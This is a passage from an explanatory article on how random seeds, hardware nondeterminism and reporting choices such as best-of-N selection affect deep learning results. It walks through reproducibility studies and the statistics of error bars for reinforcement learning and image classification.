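# Reporting deep learning results across random seeds since 2018

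## Random seeds, training runs and what counts as reproducing a result

Deep learning trains neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and involves further random choices, so training the same network twice on the same data produces different models with different scores. A random seed is a number that fixes these choices by initialising the pseudorandom generator that supplies them. A run is one complete training, normally with its own seed. Seed variation is the spread of scores across runs that differ only in their random choices.

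Papers that propose a new method mostly compare it with older ones in a table of scores. Readers need to know whether the same method would win if the researchers trained everything again, which they cannot tell from one run per method. Peter Henderson and colleagues made this point about reinforcement learning in 2018, and researchers have argued since then about how to report results.

In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) compared two image classifiers, treating ResNet56 as the established method and ResNet38 as the supposed improvement. Over 16 training runs each, ResNet56 averaged 91.2% accuracy and ResNet38 averaged 90.3%, a difference too consistent to attribute to chance. But the worst ResNet56 run scored 90.4% and the best ResNet38 run scored 91.4%. A researcher who trained each network once and got those two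 runs would have reported a one-point gain for the weaker network. That is the most misleading of the 256 possible pairings, but readers of a table with one run per method can't tell which pairing they are seeing.

### How a trained network gets its score

In supervised learning, a network learns from labelled examples, such as photographs labelled with the object they show. The software measures the network's error on a small batch of examples, uses the gradient to work out which way to move each weight to reduce that error, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. It repeats this many thousands of times. Researchers divide their data into a training set for adjusting the weights, a validation set for choosing between settings or saved versions of the model, and a test set held back for the final score. Pham and colleagues split CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images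 in ten classes, into 50,000 images for training, 7,500 for validation and 2,500 for testing. The reported accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly.

Reinforcement learning has no such fixed collection of examples. An agent (the learning program) acts in an environment, often a game or a simulated robot, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Its score is the return, the sum of the rewards in one episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1:

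G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹R_T

where T is the number of steps in the episode. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a maze with a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing before it. With γ at 0.99, an agent that reaches the goal in 15 to 17 steps earns a return of about 0.84 to 0.86. Researchers then average the returns over the whole of training, or take the level at the end, and that is the score of the run. The agent generates its own training data as it goes. If it stumbles on the goal early, everything it learns from afterwards is different, which gives chance more room than it has in supervised learning.

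### What the seed fixes

In a supervised run, the seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples. It also fixes which parts of the network dropout switches off during training, and how data augmentation flips and crops images to add variety to a limited set. Reinforcement learning adds the random actions an agent takes to explore, and chance events in the environment, such as starting positions and simulated noise. Patterson and colleagues distinguish the agent's seed from the environment's. A single program may also have several seeds. Pham and colleagues had to set four, in three different pieces of software, to fix the random choices in one training program.

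In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that varying a single source of randomness produced almost as much variation in accuracy as varying every source at once. They used a 14-layer network with about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, varied one source at a time, and trained 100 networks for each. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 for the order of the data and 0.23 for augmentation. When everything varied at once, it was 0.26.

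Their explanation is that training itself magnifies small differences. They trained a network twice with identical settings, but in the second run they changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that 32-bit numbers allow. After three passes through the training data, one network had reached 41.27% accuracy and the other 30.85%. By the end of training they had reached 90.12% and 90.0%, but their weights differed. Over many runs, these one-bit changes produced roughly as much spread as any other source. So even a tiny change to the weights causes close to the full amount of seed variation.

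### What the seed leaves open

Some variation between runs remains even when the seed is fixed. Computers round the result of every calculation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 comes to 1. A graphics processor (GPU), the chip used for most deep learning, splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads. In the fastest methods, each thread adds its part to the total when it finishes, and the finishing order changes from run to run. *DASH* (2026), a paper on this problem in language model training, found that gradients from identical calculations differed by around one part in ten thousand in absolute size.

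Summers and Dinneen found that, with every seed fixed, the unordered arithmetic in cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural network operations, still produced a standard deviation of 0.22 points across trained networks, about the same as changing the initial weights. No seed controls this arithmetic, so a user can only switch it off, which made the operations about 15% slower in their tests.

Pham and colleagues found the same on a larger scale. They trained WideResNet-28-10, a network of 36.5 million weights, 16 times on CIFAR-100 (images in 100 classes) with the same seeds, software and model of GPU. Accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. For the class "camel", with only 21 test images, it ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. The ResNet runs in their comparison of two classifiers also shared a fixed seed. Very small networks varied less. For one with about 7,000 weights, the largest gap between fixed-seed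 runs was 0.1 points. Of 901 researchers and practitioners who answered their survey, 83.8% did not know of this kind of variation or were unsure whether it existed.

Software settings can remove most nondeterminism in training, but with drawbacks. The PyTorch documentation page *Reproducibility* (2018, last updated October 2025) describes settings that make the deep learning library use deterministic operations and stop the program with an error where none exists. Even then, it does not guarantee identical results across versions of the library, across platforms, or between a GPU and a CPU. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that such settings do not carry over from one GPU design to another, because the designs schedule their work differently. Two models trained on different GPUs may have similar accuracy but disagree on many individual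 predictions.

Making training exactly repeatable now slows it down less than it used to. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese language model, describes training code that does all its additions in a fixed order with minimal loss of speed. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports three training runs of 2,000 steps that ended with bit-for-bit identical weights. In a language model with a billion weights, its method kept the time per training step within 0.5% of the unordered versions. Repeating a large run exactly is now practical, at least on fixed hardware and software.

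Trained models show a related effect when they generate output. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, gave the image generator SDXL the same prompt and seed twice, once alone and once in a batch with other requests. The two images always differed slightly, but repeating either set-up exactly gave an identical image. With some other models, the difference was clearly visible.

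### Three things "reproducible" can mean

Suppose a laboratory does all this and can repeat its run to the last bit. It has achieved one of three separate aims. Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, tell them apart with terms from Goodman and colleagues, who proposed them in 2016:

- Methods reproducibility: the original code, run again, gives the same results.
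- Results reproducibility: a new implementation of the method gives statistically similar values.
- Inferential reproducibility: a different experimental set-up leads to the same conclusion.

A fixed seed serves only the first aim. Rerunning the code with seed 42 gives the same number every time, but doesn't show what seed 43 would give. To judge whether a new score is "statistically similar" to the published one, a reader needs to know how widely scores vary across seeds, which a single run can't show. A fixed seed is even less help with the third aim, because a finding that method A beats method B under one seed has so far been shown only for that seed.

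Bouthillier and colleagues showed that a ranking of models from one round of training may not hold when the models are retrained. They trained eight network designs several times on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with new random choices each time, and ranked the designs by accuracy after each round. The ranking changed greatly between rounds on MNIST but was much steadier for the same designs on CIFAR-100, a harder task. It was impossible to tell whether a ranking was stable without retraining the networks.

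They concede that someone who wants a model to use may care most about the best trained network. But a scientific claim is usually about the design, and each trained network is only one sample of what that design can produce. Fixed seeds are still useful for debugging, because they let engineers reproduce a bug or a sudden jump in training error while looking for its cause. Getting the same number again with the same seed doesn't show that the design produces it reliably.

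Definitions of reproducibility vary. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed, and in 2020 it swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). "Reproduced" now means that a different team got the result with the original authors' materials, and "replicated" means that a different team got it with its own materials. Older badges use the two words the other way round. *Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility* (2023) uses a different scheme, based on whether the outcomes, the analysis or only the interpretation stays the same.

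In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers published since 2017 and sorted them into eight groups by their main concern.

| Concern | Question | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Can the original authors get the result again with their own code and data? | 12.9% |
| Reproducibility | Can another team get it with the original code and data? | 16.8% |
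| Replicability | Can another team get a matching result with different code or data? | 15.8% |
| Adaptability | Does the original code give the original authors similar results on new data? | 4.0% |
| Model selection | How can one reliably decide which of several models is better? | 19.8% |
| Label and data quality | Does the labelling process give stable labels with few errors? | 4.0% |
| Meta and incentive | What encourages or discourages rigour? | 13.9% |
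| Maintainability | Does the work keep running as people, code and data change? | 12.9% |

Raff and colleagues discuss setting seeds under repeatability. They place the work of Bouthillier and colleagues under model selection, the largest group. Model selection is also the concern of someone reading a results table.

### Five runs and their error bars

Researchers who train a model several times have to summarize the results. For example, five runs of one reinforcement learning method that differ only in their seeds might score 1,000, 1,500, 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000. Reporting only the mean, 2,000, gives a point estimate, which is a single number with no statement of its uncertainty.

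The standard deviation measures how far individual runs lie from the mean. The distances here are 1,000, 500, 0, 500 and 1,000. Their squares add up to 2,500,000. Dividing by four (one less than the number of runs) gives 625,000, and the square root of that, about 791, is the standard deviation. More runs would make this figure more accurate but would not bring it closer to zero, because the method's results vary that much from run to run.

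The standard error measures the uncertainty of the mean. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 791/√5, or about 354. Unlike the standard deviation, it tends to shrink as runs are added. Twenty runs with the same spread would bring it down to about 177.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range with a stated reliability. The usual version, the t-interval, is

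mean ± t × (standard deviation / √n)

where n is the number of runs and t is a multiplier from a standard table. For 95% confidence and five runs t is 2.776, so the interval reaches from about 1,018 to 2,982. The multiplier is large because five runs give only a rough idea of the spread: Patterson and colleagues list 4.303 for three runs and 2.262 for ten, and it sinks towards 1.96 as runs accumulate. The 95% describes the procedure. If many laboratories each trained five networks and computed such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean, a share that statisticians call coverage. This holds as long as the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

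The bootstrap doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve. A computer draws five scores at random from the five observed ones, putting each back before the next draw, so some scores can appear more than once and others not at all. One resample might be 1,000, 1,000, 2,000, 2,500 and 2,500, with a mean of 1,800. The computer repeats this perhaps 10,000 times and cuts off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the means, which leaves an interval of 1,400 to 2,600 for the five runs. This is much narrower than the t-interval because the bootstrap tends to understate the uncertainty with so few runs.

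The same five runs can therefore appear in a chart in any of these ways:

| Error bar around 2,000 | Range | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| ± one standard deviation | 1,209 to 2,791 | Scatter of individual runs |
| ± one standard error | 1,646 to 2,354 | Uncertainty of the mean, at about 63% confidence |
| 95% bootstrap interval | 1,400 to 2,600 | Uncertainty of the mean, probably understated |
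| 95% t-interval | 1,018 to 2,982 | Uncertainty of the mean, if scores roughly follow a bell curve |

The shortest bar is the standard error, and it is the easiest to misread. Motulsky (2014), in *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, warns that some readers mistake it for the scatter of the data, and that its confidence level changes with the sample size, from 58% for three measurements to 68% for large samples. Suppose an older method has a true mean of exactly 2,500. That value lies well outside the standard-error bar, so the new method looks clearly worse. But it also lies comfortably inside the 95% t-interval, so five runs have not ruled out that the two methods have equal means. Whether more runs would settle the matter depends on the experiment's statistical power, the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists.

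Error bars cannot account for outcomes that did not occur in the runs. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN, a well-known reinforcement learning method, on a small navigation task where about 5% of runs go badly wrong. A sample of ten runs has about a 60% chance of containing no such failures. In the sample they show, all ten runs went well, and four of the intervals they computed from it lay entirely above their best estimate of the true mean.

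## How the choice of seeds changes results in deep reinforcement learning

Chance can affect results more in reinforcement learning than in image classification because the agent generates its own training data. An image classifier trains on the same images whatever the seed. But suppose a simulated robot is learning to walk. In one run, its first random movements tip it forward a little and earn some reward, so training makes those movements more likely. In another run, it only falls over, so its data contain no forward steps to reinforce.

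In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) call this a cascading effect. They trained DQN, which learns to estimate the future reward of each possible action, to play the Atari game Breakout. When they fixed every random choice, five runs gave identical scores throughout. They then let one source of randomness vary at a time, with five runs for each.

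| Source left to chance | Average final score | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 146.7 | 0% |
| Choice of stored experience to train on | 132.8 | 6.7% |
| Order of additions on the GPU | 126.5 | 12.4% |
| Random exploratory actions | 126.9 | 16.9% |
| Game randomly repeats the agent's last action | 29.0 | 37.7% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 43.6% |

Five runs per source of randomness are too few to rank the sources reliably. But GPU rounding differences alone produced a spread of 12% of the average score. In Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers, which were about 90% accurate, the same kind of rounding changed accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. In every Breakout group with some randomness, the runs stayed close together at first and drifted apart during training.

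Results can vary across seeds even without neural networks. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained a simulated humanoid with 100 seeds. Its controller only multiplied sensor readings by a table of numbers, which random search improved. The fastest quarter of the runs reached the target score within 13 minutes, while half needed more than 21 minutes.

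Agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience don't have this feedback between behaviour and data. For four such methods, *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) reports variances across seeds that correspond to standard deviations of roughly 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points in success rate, and calls them small. This is consistent with the feedback explanation, although the paper includes no comparison with the same methods trained on data they collected themselves.

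### Ten runs of one algorithm

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, studied two algorithms that other researchers often used as baselines for judging new ones. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains a second network to predict how much reward an action will bring, and shifts the agent towards actions with high predictions. The tasks were HalfCheetah, in which a flat two-legged figure has to run, and Hopper, in which a single leg has to hop without falling.

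Published scores for these baselines already differed. After 500 rounds of training on HalfCheetah, TRPO had an average return of 1,914 in an earlier benchmark and 3,576 in Islam and colleagues' own runs, which used different settings. To find out how much the seed alone could change the results, Islam and colleagues took their best settings and trained each algorithm ten times on each task, changing only the seed. They then split the ten runs at random into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve, which shows the return as training proceeds.

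For TRPO on HalfCheetah, the two curves looked as if they came from different algorithms (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). The t statistic is the gap between two averages divided by the standard error of that gap. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if only chance separates the groups. For TRPO on Hopper, the same comparison showed no clear difference (t = 2.22, p = 0.18). Islam and colleagues also noticed that some well-known codebases included tools for searching for the best seed. They advised researchers to average more than five runs and to state how many they used.

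*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) brought the HalfCheetah split to a much wider audience when it appeared at a major conference in 2018. It gives the same t and p values as the earlier report, to four decimal places, so the two reports describe the same experiment and the second is not a replication.

The published values, t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, are averages of t-tests over the whole of training, as a footnote in the earlier paper explains. A single t-test on two groups of five runs with t = −9.09 would give a p-value of about 0.00002. Scores at neighbouring points on a learning curve are closely related, so the tests are not independent and the averaged p-value does not have its usual meaning. The gap between the curves was real, but p = 0.0016 is a poor guide to how unusual it was.

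### Four algorithms on four tasks

The split was a small part of Henderson and colleagues' work. They tested four algorithms on four tasks. The algorithms were TRPO, DDPG, PPO (proximal policy optimization, a simpler relative of TRPO) and ACKTR, which chooses its steps by approximating the curvature of the training objective. The tasks were HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d (a two-legged walker) and Swimmer (a jointed figure in a fluid). Later summaries sometimes list these incorrectly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), for example, lists six tasks and five algorithms, including TD3 and SAC, which were not in the experiments.

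They ran each setting five times, with the same five seeds throughout, and computed 95% bootstrap intervals for the mean return. These are the results for three of the tasks:

| Task | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 (3,664 to 6,574) | 3,889 (2,288 to 5,132) | 1,255 (1,000 to 1,465) | 3,043 (1,920 to 4,166) |
| Hopper | 1,632 (608 to 2,370) | 2,547 (1,876 to 3,218) | 2,965 (2,855 to 3,076) | 2,716 (2,589 to 2,848) |
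| Walker2d | 1,582 (902 to 2,175) | 2,285 (1,246 to 3,236) | 3,073 (2,958 to 3,183) | 2,927 (2,515 to 3,361) |

Some of these intervals are wider than most improvements a new method might offer. On Walker2d, ACKTR's average was 44% higher than DDPG's, but a t-test gave p = 0.33, so five runs were not enough to tell the two apart. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because these are bootstrap intervals from only five runs. Both the spread and the ranking depend on the task. TRPO's interval on Hopper is only about 220 points wide. DDPG has the highest average on HalfCheetah and the lowest on Hopper, so a paper that showed only HalfCheetah would make DDPG look better than one that showed both.

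Choices that papers often leave out affected results at least as much as the seed did. PPO averaged 2,790 on Hopper when the network that chooses actions had two layers of 64 units, and 61 when it had layers of 400 and 300 units. Three public implementations of TRPO, with networks of the same size, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. More seeds would narrow the error bar around each of those three averages but would not bring the averages closer together. A confidence interval over seeds therefore covers only the uncertainty that comes from the seed, and a new method can look good because it was compared with a weak implementation of the old one.

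Henderson and colleagues drew these recommendations from their results:

- Tune the baseline methods until they at least match their originally published scores.
- Run many trials with different seeds and average over all of them, unless choosing a seed is explicitly part of the algorithm.
- Report confidence intervals and test whether differences are statistically significant.
- Show results on a wide range of tasks.
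- Publish every setting, implementation detail and evaluation procedure, for the baselines as well as the new method. They called this the most important step.

They also asked for videos of the trained agents, because the return alone may not show what an agent has learned. In Swimmer, an agent can get a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, which is higher than PPO's average of 108.

They wrote that no specific number of seeds could serve as a general recommendation, and suggested using power analysis to estimate how many a given comparison needs.

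### How often five runs mislead

The famous plot shows one of the 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. It demonstrates that five runs per group can produce a convincing false difference, but not how often this happens.

Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of those splits will look striking whatever the scores are. For example, if the runs score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, putting the five lowest in one group and the five highest in the other gives averages of 3 and 8, and a t-test gives t = 5 and p = 0.001. Seven of the 126 splits, or 5.6%, give a p-value below 0.05, which is close to the 5% expected by chance. A researcher who splits the runs at random and applies the test properly will therefore usually find no significant difference.

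Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, used real runs to measure how often statistical tests give false positives. In their first example, two sets of five DDPG runs on HalfCheetah differed significantly (p = 0.031) even though only their seeds were different. They then took 42 runs of one DDPG variant, repeatedly drew two random groups from them, and counted how often the difference between the groups was statistically significant. With five runs per group and a nominal error rate of 5%, the false positive rate was slightly above 5% for Welch's t-test (which allows the two groups to have different spreads) and about 10% for a test based on bootstrap intervals.

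So the split experiment is a good reason to distrust learning curves compared by eye, but a weaker reason to distrust five-run comparisons that use a proper test. Most papers of that period included only the curves. Readers who compare only the averages will almost always see a winner, because two averages are rarely equal even when the algorithm is the same. If the standard deviation across runs is s, the gap between two five-run averages of the same algorithm has a standard deviation of s × √(2/5), or about 0.63 s. When s is half the average score, which is not rare in these tasks, chance alone will often produce a gap of 30%.

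### The many scores of one trained agent

A trained agent doesn't get the same score every time it plays, but the comparisons so far treat each run as a single number. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained A2C, ACKTR and a version of PPO on five Atari games, with ten seeds each. A2C is a simpler method in which one network chooses actions and another judges them. Each trained agent then played its game 100 times. The researchers left out the randomly repeated actions that others often add to make Atari games less predictable.

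The scores of individual agents still varied widely. In Breakout, the PPO agents' scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level, but the usual summary, an average of 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2, doesn't show this. If the standard error was calculated over all 1,000 games, the standard deviation of a single game is about 100 points. Such an error bar can also badly understate how much the average would change with ten new seeds, because the 1,000 games come from only ten independent training runs.

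In the game Q*bert, the scores of individual A2C agents formed two clusters. The average score, 2,425, fell between them, where the agents seldom scored. In Space Invaders, two clusters appeared only in the pooled scores of all ten agents, which means that some seeds had produced better agents than others. An average with an error bar looks much the same whether the clusters come from individual agents or from differences between seeds.

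Clary and colleagues recommend that researchers let each trained agent play many games and publish the whole distribution of scores for several seeds. Playing these games takes far less computation than training. The distributions let readers distinguish variation in a single agent's play from variation between training runs, but extra games can't replace additional training runs.

### Reporting only the best runs

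Best-of-N reporting means training N runs and publishing only the best of them. The published score then rises with N even if the algorithm stays the same. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution, the standard bell curve. If a single run has probability Φ(x) of landing below a score x, all N runs land below it with probability Φ(x) to the power N, which shrinks quickly as N grows. The expected best score is

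mean + c × standard deviation

where c depends only on N. The table applies this to an algorithm with a true mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 791, the figures from the five example runs in the previous section.

| Runs trained | c | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 0.56 | about 2,450 |
| 5 | 1.16 | about 2,920 |
| 10 | 1.54 | about 3,220 |
| 20 | 1.87 | about 3,480 |
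| 100 | 2.51 | about 3,980 |

On these figures, comparing the best of ten runs with another group's average would show an improvement of about 60%, even if both groups used the same algorithm.

Using the same N for every method only partly solves the problem, because the expected best of N runs exceeds the mean by an amount proportional to the spread. Suppose method A has a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 200, while method B has a mean of 1,900 and a standard deviation of 500. The expected best of five runs is about 2,230 for A and 2,480 for B, so B ranks higher despite being worse on average and less reliable. Clary and colleagues make the same point about choosing agents by their maximum score, which favours high variance over high expected performance.

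Milder versions of this appeared in influential papers. *Scalable trust-region method for deep reinforcement learning using Kronecker-factored approximation* (Wu, Mansimov and colleagues, 2017), which introduced ACKTR, averaged the three best of eight seeds for each method in one of its tables. If scores are normally distributed, this raises the expected average by about 0.92 standard deviations. The paper disclosed the procedure and applied it to all three methods in the table, so it inflated the absolute scores more than it distorted the comparison, although it favors methods whose scores vary more across seeds. For most of its Atari games, the paper used a single seed.

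*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) selected the best runs only for its new methods. One chart compares their learning speed with that of DQN. The DQN curves average five unselected runs with different seeds, while the curves for the new methods average the best five of 50 runs. If only the seed had varied, choosing the top five of 50 would raise the average by about 1.7 standard deviations. But the 50 runs also used different learning rates (the size of each training step), so part of the selection was ordinary tuning, and readers can't tell from the chart how much was tuning and how much was the choice of seeds. Henderson and colleagues cited both papers as examples of top-N selection.

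A researcher can also pick the best result within a run. Nagarajan and colleagues tested each Breakout agent 80 times during training and compared its best score with its last. In the five groups with some randomness, the average best score was 12% to 21% higher than the average last score. They reported both because picking the best score was common in Atari research.

Someone who needs only one good agent can reasonably keep the best of several trained with different seeds. They should then test it on new games, because its top score was partly due to luck in the games used to choose it.

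### Failed runs and how to prevent them

Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, found that much of the variation between runs came from a fault they could repair. They studied a leading algorithm derived from DDPG that learns to control simulated robots from camera images, chose the five tasks with the highest relative variance, and trained 40 runs on each. In the walking task, most runs did well, but a few never learned anything, and those failures accounted for most of the variation.

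The researchers looked for the cause by elimination. They started pairs of runs with the same initial weights and the same first experiences, and let everything else vary. The scores within a pair were almost uncorrelated, so no starting weights were consistently better or worse than others. This is consistent with the Breakout experiment, where changing only the initial weights produced a wide spread, because one source of randomness is enough to make two runs diverge, as in Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers. Giving the agent better visual features at the start did not help much.

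In the failed runs, the problem was instead that the agent's output stayed at its limits. The agent's network passes its output through a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, the limits of what the robot's joints can do. The numbers going into this function were so large that they fell where it is almost flat. The gradient there is close to zero, so the network learned almost nothing. All runs seemed to start in this state, and most escaped it.

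Rescaling the values in the network's second-to-last layer to a fixed overall size prevented much of this. Bjorck and colleagues combined it with a penalty on extreme outputs and some extra training of the visual features, and ran another 40 seeds:

| Task | Original agent: mean (standard deviation) | Modified agent: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 769 (350) | 964 (6) |
| Reacher hard | 678 (167) | 893 (120) |
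| Finger turn hard | 279 (221) | 654 (183) |
| Hopper hop | 176 (90) | 231 (41) |
| Acrobot swingup | 122 (76) | 228 (59) |

With two further changes, the average standard deviation over 21 tasks fell to less than a third of its original value, and average scores rose. This is good evidence that researchers can reduce seed variation by improving the algorithm as well as by averaging over seeds. However, the evidence covers one agent on one set of tasks, and the changes depend on that agent's design. A handful of runs of the modified agent would be plenty for most comparisons on the walking task, but on the finger-turning task, where rewards are rare, the standard deviation is still 183 points. Two five-run averages of the same agent on that task would often differ by more than 100 points.

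## How much supervised results vary with the seed, and whether it matters

Supervised learning scores often vary by a few tenths of a percentage point across seeds, usually much less than reinforcement learning scores do. But many published improvements are just as small, so the choice of seed can still change which method looks better.

### A published ranking that reversed

Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, found such a case in named entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, places and organisations in a text. The usual score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of marked names that are correct) with recall R (the share of real names that the system finds):

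F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In 2016, Lample and colleagues reported an F1 of 90.94% for their neural network on this task. Ma and Hovy reported 91.21% for theirs the same year and concluded that it was significantly better. Reimers and Gurevych ran both groups' code many times, changing only the seed.

| System | Published F1 | Seeds | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21% | 86 | 89.99% | 90.64% | 91.00% |
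| Lample and colleagues | 90.94% | 41 | 90.19% | 90.81% | 91.14% |

The ranking reversed, with Lample and colleagues' system having the higher median and the smaller spread. None of the 86 runs of Ma and Hovy's system reached its published score, perhaps because the original run was lucky or the set-up differed.

Reimers and Gurevych also compared the best and worst runs of Ma and Hovy's system using a randomization test, which checks whether two sets of answers to the same test questions differ by more than chance would allow. The difference was significant (p < 0.0001, after correcting for the number of seeds), even though the same program had produced both networks. Such a test can show that two trained networks differ, but not that one method is better than another, because it doesn't account for how the results would change if the networks were trained again.

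Validation scores, which many researchers use to choose between runs, did not reliably predict test scores. For Lample and colleagues' system, the correlation between the two was only 0.23. The run with the best validation score got 90.31% on the test set, while the run with the second-best got 91.00%.

To find out how common such gaps are, Reimers and Gurevych drew 1,830 network configurations at random for five language tasks and trained each twice with different seeds. The median gap between the two runs ranged from 0.17 points for the easiest tasks to 0.72 points for the hardest. In the most extreme pair, one run scored 82.5% and the other 74.3%. For named entity recognition, the median gap was 0.38 points, more than the 0.27 points that separated the two published systems.

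### Image classifiers with overlapping scores

The unstable MNIST rankings in Bouthillier and colleagues' 2019 paper came from a larger experiment with ten network designs, six image datasets and ten seeds. The researchers picked one run of each design at random, ranked the designs, and repeated this 1,000 times. The designs' scores overlapped most on the easier datasets, presumably because nearly all the designs do well on them.

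Poor tuning could also have made the rankings unstable, so the researchers ran the experiment in two ways. They first trained every design with settings that others had published for ResNets, then searched for good settings for each design separately, with the same budget for each. The scores overlapped about as much in both versions. Some rankings were consistent. The 19-layer version of a design called VGG beat the 11-layer version on every dataset. But the larger ResNets did no better than the smaller ones, perhaps because the researchers trained without data augmentation.

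Picard (2021) tried many more seeds on fewer networks in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, whose title refers to a line of code that sets the seed. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

| Dataset and network | Seeds | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short training | 10,000 | 90.02% | 0.23 | 89.01% | 90.83% |
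| CIFAR-10, longer training | 500 | 90.70% | 0.20 | 90.14% | 91.41% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 50 | 75.48% | 0.10 | 75.25% | 75.69% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 pretrained without labels | 50 | 75.15% | 0.08 | 74.98% | 75.35% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer pretrained without labels | 50 | 76.83% | 0.11 | 76.63% | 77.09% |

On ImageNet, the best and worst seeds were 0.37 to 0.46 points apart, which Picard rounds to about 0.5. According to Picard, computer vision researchers widely treat a gap of that size as a real improvement, and it can help get a paper into a selective conference.

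The gap between the best and worst run grows with the number of runs, so it means little by itself. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected gap is about 4.5 standard deviations for 50 runs and 7.7 for 10,000. This equals 0.45 points for the first ImageNet network and 1.8 points for the short CIFAR-10 training. Picard found almost exactly these gaps, so the extreme seeds look like the ordinary ends of a bell curve. Two ImageNet runs with randomly chosen seeds would differ by more than 0.28 points about one time in 20, and a gap of half a point would be very rare.

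A researcher would have to try many seeds to gain half a point by luck, but Picard argues that researchers can do this unintentionally. Someone who repeatedly adjusts a model and keeps whichever version scores higher is also trying new random outcomes, even if the adjustments do nothing. Conferences then choose among more than 10,000 computer vision submissions a year, and high scores impress reviewers. This plausibly explains how luck gets into published results, although the experiments didn't measure how often it happens.

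The ImageNet figures are probably too low for networks trained from scratch. To save computation, Picard started all 50 runs from the same pretrained weights, so the seed affected only the final layer's initial weights and the later training.

### Which random choices matter most

In all these experiments the researchers kept the same split between training and test data and didn't repeat the search for hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much the split and the search matter compared with the initial weights. They used five tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 images, outlining objects in photographs, two language tasks, and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. The experiments took about eight years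 of GPU time.

For each source of randomness within training, they trained 200 times, randomizing only that source each time. To imitate collecting a new dataset, they pooled all the examples, drew a new training set from the pool with replacement, and tested on examples they had not drawn. To vary the hyperparameters, they ran 20 independent searches with each of three common search methods, with up to 200 trials per search.

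The choice of data caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, which means less than about 70% of the standard deviation. The order of the training examples caused about as much variance as the initial weights, and so did the hyperparameter searches on average. These contributions don't add up to the total, which fits Summers and Dinneen's finding that a single source can produce nearly the full spread.

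Data matter so much mainly because test sets are small. If a classifier has probability p of getting each example right, its score on n test examples has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, the binomial standard deviation of test accuracy is 0.95 points with 1,000 test examples and 0.3 points with 10,000. In the three classification tasks that Bouthillier and colleagues checked, the binomial formula came close to the spread they observed when they resampled the data.

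They therefore advise researchers to vary as many sources of randomness as possible. This may seem strange, because more randomness makes individual scores less alike. But it makes their average more accurate. Suppose that a researcher trains 100 networks with different initial weights and tests them all on the same data. If those test examples happen to be easy, all 100 scores are too high, and so is their average. Bouthillier and colleagues express this as

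variance of the average = V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρ × V

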